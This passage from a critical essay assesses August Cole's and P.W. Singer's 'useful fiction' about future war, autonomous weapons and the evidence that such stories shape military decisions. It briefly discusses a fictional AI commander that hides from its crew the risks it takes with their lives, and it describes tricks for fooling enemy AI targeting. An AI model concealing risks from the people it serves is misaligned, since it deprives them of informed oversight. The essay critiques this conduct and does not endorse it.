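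Cole's reason for expecting autonomy makes the problem worse. If combat moves faster than people can think, they can't properly check a machine's plan during the fighting. They can limit beforehand where, when and at what it may fire, and they can keep a way to stop it, as Freestone does when she aborts the drone strike in *An Eye For A Storm*. Neither measure would have revealed what Churchill was hiding from its crew, so the machine would also need a rule requiring it to disclose the risks it is taking with its soldiers' lives.

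### What Cole recommends

In his early nonfiction on the subject, Cole mostly asks questions. Defense One's *How Should We Treat Our Military Robots?* (2017) opens with him at a conference, watching a video in which an engineer uses a hockey stick to push a box away from a robot trying to pick it up. The audience of investors and engineers laughed, then grew uneasy. Cole worried that people's feelings about lifelike machines would distort decisions about using them. He was also concerned about the black-box problem and the possibility that someone might invent a capability that quickly escaped human control. He asked whether it was time to think about "Computational Laws of Armed Conflict." He called the idea sensible but far-reaching and did not say what the laws should contain.

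In *Left of Beep*, Cole (2021) called for an Algorithmic Warfare Group, modeled on the Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group, which had sent advisers to help units in Iraq and Afghanistan deal with roadside bombs and other new threats. The new group would start with about two dozen advisers and researchers. Most would come from computer and data science and learn basic soldiering. They would first join special operations teams in places such as the Baltics and the Arctic, and have a direct line to senior commanders.

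Their first job would be to fool enemy AI. In the short story that opens the article, an adviser named Willie glues foam mushrooms and a giant ladybug to an armored vehicle in Lithuania so that the software in Russian drones will take it for a civilian van. Steckler recalls a real case in which US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. But Cole doesn't discuss the legal risk. The law of war allows camouflage but forbids killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. The trick also gives the enemy a reason to shoot at civilian vans.

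The group's second job would be to work out which data troops need in wartime and help set rules for sharing it before a crisis begins. Cole hoped American military standards for the ethical use of data could become strict enough for companies to want to copy them. In *Giant Fake Ladybugs on Tanks?*, a commentary for PRIO, Fisher (2021) welcomed this part of the plan because biased data produces biased AI.

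The proposal also contains Cole's most practical answer to the problem of trust. In the opening story, the lieutenant tells Willie that he trusts him, but not the AIs behind him. Willie can explain the machine and will die with the platoon if the ladybug fails, so the lieutenant has better grounds for trust than a soothing voice would give him, although Willie could still be wrong about the software.

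Cole has been most direct about weapons in his advice to Norway. In *Autonomy and asymmetry*, an essay he first wrote for the country's defense commission, Cole (2023) recommends investing in "seek-and-destroy weapons systems capable of semi- or fully autonomous target selection." Norway has a small force to guard 385,000 square kilometers of territory and more than 25,000 kilometers of coastline. Armed robots could patrol the sparsely populated north and help stop a Russian invasion, with less risk to Norwegians and, Cole argues, greater precision. He acknowledges the ethical issues and says Norway must define responsible use of armed autonomous drones on its own territory, but he doesn't offer a definition.

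Cole supports armed autonomous patrols, deception of enemy software and wide use of AI in decisions. He wants rules on data and responsible use, but in his essays for Defense One, War on the Rocks and Norway he names no weapon that he would forbid. He does not appear to have taken a public position on banning autonomous weapons, though a complete ban would prevent Norway from following his advice.

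Cole has also had a commercial interest in the subject. Defense One identifies him with SparkCognition, an AI company he consulted for, and lists two articles he wrote with its founder, Amir Husain. One proposes launching swarms of explosive drones from submarines to stop new Russian missiles. This interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is relevant when he recommends buying more autonomous systems.

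### Does ethics help an army win?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, a paper from the PRIO project, Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024) examine the ethical issues phase by phase, from the collection of data and intelligence, through command and control, to the use of weapons. They argue that using AI ethically gives an army a military advantage because it helps with alliances, makes the use of AI sustainable and improves work with private companies.

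Some evidence supports the point about companies. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the program behind today's targeting system, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon lost time and talent, but other firms took over the work, and Maven is now far more powerful than it was then. However, the Atlantic Council's *Cole publishes with the Peace Research Institute Oslo on AI* (2024) quotes Cole as saying that whichever states or other groups adopt these technologies will probably find asymmetries they can turn to their advantage. This would be true of an unscrupulous army too. Ethical conduct may often help an army, but the case for it must also hold when ethical conduct doesn't help.

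### A ban or a faster start

One argument for banning autonomous weapons does not depend on how well they work. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) asks what it means to honor an enemy's dignity, and whether some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences. Many supporters of a ban argue that a machine cannot recognize a person as a human being, and so should never choose whom to kill. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

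"Automated Valor" contains such a weapon, though the story treats it as ordinary equipment. Sticky releases 40 "roaches," crawling explosives the size of a deck of cards that find enemy soldiers by detecting the carbon dioxide in their breath. Civilians and soldiers trying to surrender also exhale carbon dioxide, and about 270 civilians live in the building above. JoJo checks that no civilians are near the expected center of the fight, but after that the roaches find their targets on their own.

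Defenders of such weapons can reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognize anyone either. But a gunner chooses where the shell lands, whereas Sticky leaves that choice to the roaches. The dignity argument is strong against weapons that hunt people and much weaker against those that shoot down missiles or sink unmanned ships. In "A glimmer of hope", an enemy robot submarine makes this distinction. It is looking for warships, so it repeatedly passes a life raft without attacking, and the survivors aboard live, though they feel insulted. Cole's advice to Norway would be easier to defend if it made the same distinction.

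Steckler argues that the United States should adopt autonomous drones faster, because it may be too late once a major war begins. The country would need substitutes for Chinese parts and far more factories, and its forces would have to change how they train and fight. He wants to keep safeguards while moving faster. He says the Pentagon should modernize testing and oversight, pay for teams that try to break the systems, and keep meaningful human authority over the use of force, since soldiers will use AI only as far as they trust it. An early start would give them years to learn how a machine behaves when it is damaged, hacked or short of time, compared with the four months Churchill's crew had been with theirs.

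## Does useful fiction improve military decisions?

Most of the evidence that Cole and Singer offer shows that important people read their stories. Much less of it concerns what those people decided, and hardly any concerns whether they decided well. Readership alone doesn't show that the stories improve decisions, because an officer can enjoy a story without changing her mind, or change her mind and make worse decisions than before.

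### The record of *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole wrote the novel to reach the leaders and thinkers who could influence future wars, according to Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, and they did reach them. By 2020, they had been invited to brief more than 75 military and government organizations, including the White House, the CIA, NATO and the Australian Parliament. That number is their own, but other accounts make it believable. The CIA's journal published *Review Ghost Fleet* in March 2016, and Defense One notes that both novels went onto US military reading lists. Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, recalls in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* that numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read the book.

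Some of this attention came before the novel was published. In Gizmodo's *How Ghost Fleet Nails the Perfect Vision of World War*, one of the authors said he had briefed 600 Navy officers and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Singer was by then a well-known writer on robots and war, so his reputation probably drew some of those audiences.

Only Cole and Singer's own account supports the claim that *Ghost Fleet* led to an investigation. They say an admiral yawned during a meeting in the "Tank," the secure room of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He explained to the man beside him that the novel had kept him up and scared him, because one of its nightmare scenarios involved his own program and had an endnote showing that it was real. The other man looked into it, which eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. Cole and Singer don't name the admirals, the program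 or the weakness, possibly for reasons of secrecy, so outsiders can't check the story. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* mentions three government investigations and changes to military training, but attributes all of them to Cole and Singer's own statements.

If the anecdote is true, it is the best example of how the method could help. The endnote pointed to a published fact that the admiral could have found in a report, and the story got him to notice it.

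The unmanned ship program is easier to check, but its link to the novel is uncertain. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started Ghost Fleet Overlord in 2018 and handed it to the Navy in March 2022, according to Seapower (2022). One of its vessels, Nomad, sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast through the Panama Canal to the West Coast, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). Cole and Singer cite a news report about the Navy's plans but quote no official on where the program's name came from. The novel borrowed its title from the Navy's nickname for its retired ships, and the name also suits ships without crews. The old ships in the novel are nearly the opposite of an experimental robot ship. Even if someone at the Pentagon borrowed the title, that wouldn't show that the plot influenced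 the ships.

In 2025 Singer and Cole went further and said that useful fiction had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise." This claim does concern decisions, but they named none of the investments. Winning approval also doesn't show that a decision was good, since a story can help a bad program get approved.

The testimonials on Useful Fiction's *Proven Impact* page mostly praise the workshops and stories as engaging. The closest to a result is a general's statement that the stories helped drive discussion about how Marine special operations forces should evolve by 2040. In *FICINT and Warfighting Assumptions* (2023), the novelist George Galdorisi, who spoke at one of Singer and Cole's events, lists American commands and colleges that now sponsor fiction contests. He also says he predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in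 a thriller he began in 2019. But Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, and judging such predictions would also require counting the thrillers about wars that did not happen.

### The Solarium story

Singer and Cole wrote "A Warning From Tomorrow," the story that opens the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's report. *Too late* (Dissent, 2020) names them as its writers, and Mike Gallagher, the congressman who co-chaired the commission, credits them on the firm's website. They cited the story as an example of useful fiction in their 2020 article without mentioning that they had written it.

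The commission was unusually successful. The CyberWire counted 75 recommendations in its report, on subjects from government organization to the use of military power. Congress enacted many of them, including one of the most important, the creation of the post of National Cyber Director, in January 2021.

This has good explanations that don't involve the story. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress who could push their own proposals into the annual defense bill, and the commission drafted legislative text for lawmakers to use. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and gave Congress a real emergency to think about. The story also came before all 75 recommendations, so it can't explain why some passed and others stalled.

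It may still have improved the chances of all of them. Gallagher says the scenario made the stakes clear to every reader, and he was in a good position to know what the commission wanted from it. He doesn't say it changed a vote. The commission could have learned more by sending half the offices in Congress a copy without the story and counting how many from each half asked for a meeting.

### What researchers have measured

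Cole and Singer's main academic support is Daniel and Musgrave's *Synthetic Experiences* (2017). In their 2020 article, they say research finds that synthetic experiences influence what policymakers do at least as much as "canonical academic sources." Daniel and Musgrave more cautiously propose a theory of how fiction could influence people, and they call the influence of popular culture "potentially great."

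Daniel and Musgrave's detailed case is Tom Clancy. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) reprints the main evidence. Senator Dan Quayle cited Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, about a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union, to show that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted help for American shipping said the novel probably had more impact than any charts he could produce. Ronald Reagan read it to prepare for his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher. Daniel and Musgrave cite another scholar's view that the novel gave Reagan some of his confidence in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons.

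Daniel and Musgrave have much less evidence about *Ghost Fleet*. Cole and Singer quote them as writing that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than conventional arguments, which is a tentative claim. In *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium on their article (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), one critic worried that they had praised the novel. They answered that they had only described its reception and suggested that it might play the same role as earlier novels about the next war.

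Other scholars in the symposium doubted even the Clancy case. David Sylvan pointed out that politicians may have read Clancy because they already believed in a strong military, in which case the books didn't change their beliefs. Valerie Hudson thought collecting public admissions of influence was an inadequate method, because everyone has so many stories in their head. Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had deliberately chosen a hard case, the top of government dealing with national survival, where skeptics would least expect a novel to matter. That reply addresses the view that fiction never reaches such officials, but not Sylvan's objection that their beliefs may have come before the books.

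Their theory also poses a problem for Cole and Singer. Daniel and Musgrave think fiction works because readers feel they have lived through the events, and they say its effect doesn't depend on delivering facts. If so, the research behind useful fiction isn't what makes it persuasive, and a careless writer who is good at suspense could persuade just as many generals.

There has been at least one experiment on fiction and autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, described it on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about such weapons and which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with murderous robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films would be on their minds. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons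 "killer robots" in a question affected the answers.

Neither the order of the questions nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Carpenter and Young concluded that most Americans who dislike these weapons do so for reasons other than science fiction.

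This finding counts against the general idea that a vivid image of a technology shifts opinion about it, but it doesn't refute Cole and Singer. The respondents were ordinary citizens reminded of films, whereas a commissioned story gives an officer a new situation in her own line of work. An experiment by Markus Appel and colleagues supports the claim that stories make strange technology easier to grasp. People who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than people who saw a different film. That understanding may not be accurate, though, since films can show robots that no engineer could build.

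No one appears to have published the experiment that would settle most of this question. In it, one group of officers would read a useful-fiction story and another would get a briefing on the same facts. Both groups would then write a plan, and judges who didn't know which group had written which plan would look for weaknesses the officers had missed.

### The general who quoted the novel

*Ghost Fleet*'s best-documented influence on a politician was one its authors did not want. In September 2017 Prabowo Subianto, a former general who led the Indonesian opposition party Gerindra, held up a copy during a talk at the University of Indonesia. In the novel, Indonesia no longer exists. On March 18, 2018, his party posted a video of a speech in which he said that other countries had declared in studies that Indonesia would be gone by 2030. According to Tempo's *Prabowo Quotes Fiction Book Content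 in His Speech*, the reason he gave was that one percent of the people controlled 80 percent of the land.

Journalists connected the "studies" to the thriller within days. Singer wrote on Twitter that of all the twists the book had brought, this might "take the cake." Nugroho (2018) reports in *Author of sci-fi novel quoted by Prabowo in fiery campaign speech* that Cole asked, "Fiction, not prediction right?" and Singer answered, "Ask the Indonesian general."

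Prabowo stood by his warning, telling reporters on March 22 that experts in strategic intelligence abroad did "scenario writing," which might take the form of a novel. Tempo's *Prabowo Clarifies Statement of Indonesia No Longer Exist in 2030* reports that he asked the journalists whether they had even read the novel. He said it was his duty to warn the country that foreigners coveted its natural wealth, and that people were free not to believe him. According to Coconuts' *‘Ghost Fleet’ fiasco*, Vice President Jusuf Kalla pointed out that the source was fiction but added that a country without unity could break up, as the Soviet Union had. An official of the ruling party spoke of "hallucinations." Prabowo lost the election the following year, won in 2024 and is now president.

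Cole's question was fair, and no author can stop a politician from misusing a book. But Prabowo's defense was close to the firm's own sales pitch, that experts had done the research and the novel was only the form it took. Two years later, Cole and Singer wrote that useful fiction could sometimes be an act of prediction. Prabowo also seems to have used the novel to support what he already thought about foreigners and Indonesia's resources, much as Sylvan suspected American politicians of using Clancy.

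Other writers' scenarios have had the same trouble. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* complains about several of them. One, a Citrini Research story about mass white-collar unemployment in 2028, made stock prices dip.

### Detail makes a story feel likely

Galdorisi told Air Force cadets that people never make decisions because of a number; they need a story. He took the line from *The Undoing Project*, Michael Lewis's book about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who helped show how stories mislead people. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's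 estimate was about three times as high, although the second scenario can't happen without the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the longer story felt more likely.

A novelist adds reasons like this on every page, but each further step makes the whole plot less likely, an objection Eric Murphy raised to *Ghost Fleet* in The Strategy Bridge. A plot that depends on five independent steps, each 70 percent likely, has about a 17 percent chance of happening. Murphy added that Cole and Singer's interviews suggested they thought such a war was possible or even probable.

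The best reply is that a planner doesn't need the whole plot to be plausible. To decide whether to inspect microchips, she needs to know how likely tampering is, not whether China would ever land troops in Hawaii. She can consider each of the five steps separately, as the admiral in the Tank did, if the anecdote is right.

Whether useful fiction improves military decisions depends on readers noticing its assumptions, and the form makes them harder to notice. Cole and Singer compare it to parents blending spinach into a fruit smoothie. Jacobsen, whose praise for storytelling appears on the firm's website, warns that fiction "smuggles in assumptions and theories" that deserve the same scrutiny as nonfiction. He recommends comparing several novels. In *2034*, by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, miscalculations by American and Chinese leaders lead to nuclear war, a possibility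 *Ghost Fleet* leaves almost entirely aside. In Mick Ryan's *White Sun War*, infantry decide a war over Taiwan.

Comparing the novels helps where they differ, but by Jacobsen's own account they share some mistakes. In all three, cyber weapons and autonomous machines work implausibly well, and the war never makes strategic sense for either side. An officer who read all three could become more confident in autonomous weapons without good reason.

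### Who pays for the story

One of Useful Fiction's principles is that "customer goals, experiences, and audiences determine the best narrative." A client seeking money for a program could therefore get a story in which the program proves decisive. Murphy suspected something like this even of *Ghost Fleet*, which no armed force had commissioned. He thought it promoted a think tank's agenda.

The sentence may mean only that the firm picks a form to suit the audience, such as a comic for young soldiers. Clients also pay for audits and wargames, and some clients want bad news. The British defense ministry said the Dstl collection might "challenge established thought" and that nothing in it counted as the ministry's view. In *Ghost Fleet*, expensive American weapons fail, which shows that Singer and Cole are willing to embarrass the Pentagon.

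But they wrote that book for the public. Their latest, *Task Force Talon*, is a novel for the US Army about a young officer defending an allied country. It combines lessons from the Army's main operations manual, recent wars, exercises and the Army's innovation efforts. The novel could be a very good way to teach the manual, but it is a poor way to find out whether the manual is wrong, since the Army supplied the doctrine and paid for the story. A client who wanted a test could ask a different writer for a second story, in which an enemy who has read the manual wins.

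### The Chinese enemy

A Chinese officer who reviewed *Ghost Fleet* for a military college accused Singer and Cole of trying to justify an American buildup in order to start a war with China. They replied in 2025 that this couldn't be the book's message, because the war in it neither starts nor ends well for the United States.

They are right that nothing in the plot recommends starting a war, but their reply is a weak answer to the charge about a buildup. Writers have long used stories in which an unprepared country loses to call for more arms. *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 story to which Daniel and Musgrave compare *Ghost Fleet*, described a German conquest of Britain, and its author was an army officer who wanted military reform.

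Jacobsen, too, criticizes the novel itself. He argues that by replacing the Communist Party with the Directorate, Singer and Cole freed themselves from having to deal with the party's real goals and limits. Their rules call for a "worthy adversary," and the Directorate is certainly competent, but its motives are invented. An American planner trying to prevent a war needs to know what Chinese leaders want and what would make them stop. She can't learn that from the Directorate, and may learn only to expect an attack.

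The worry about stereotypes has more to do with fiction in general. Vineet Thakur, another contributor to the symposium, recalls that the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe read colonial adventure stories as a child and sided with the white heroes against the "savages," until he realized he was one of the savages. Thakur doesn't accuse Cole of anything similar. Cole and Singer say a story needs characters of different races and beliefs, partly to guard against bias. The gunner in "Automated Valor" is from Taiwan, but she is on the British side. The story's Chinese sergeant is mainly someone who carries a dangerous machine, and readers learn little about why she is fighting.

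### Weapons nobody turns down

Some scholars worry that stories about autonomous weapons help bring those weapons into existence. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue that people are unsure what these weapons are and can do, so they imagine the rest, and what they imagine stimulates investment, competition and policy. Their argument is about military and popular culture as a whole. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers some evidence for it on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2016). He reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary, as a novel does when the other side already has them.

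In *The role of the military's science fiction*, Liptak describes a related complaint by Will Slocombe that armed forces take ideas for technology from science fiction and ignore its social criticism. Liptak mentions both of Cole's novels as part of the military's new interest in the genre, but the complaint is about the readers, and *Burn-In* itself contains plenty of social criticism.

Cole's defenders can point out that his stories don't advertise military machines, since the machines break, deceive their crews and get hacked. "Automated Valor" gives readers good reason to distrust a machine commander like Churchill. But the soldiers argue only about whether to obey it in this battle, and nobody asks whether the army should have put it in charge. A story could raise that question within Cole and Singer's rules. For example, two countries might agree to keep machines like Churchill out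 of command, and an inspector from one might have to work out whether the other is cheating.
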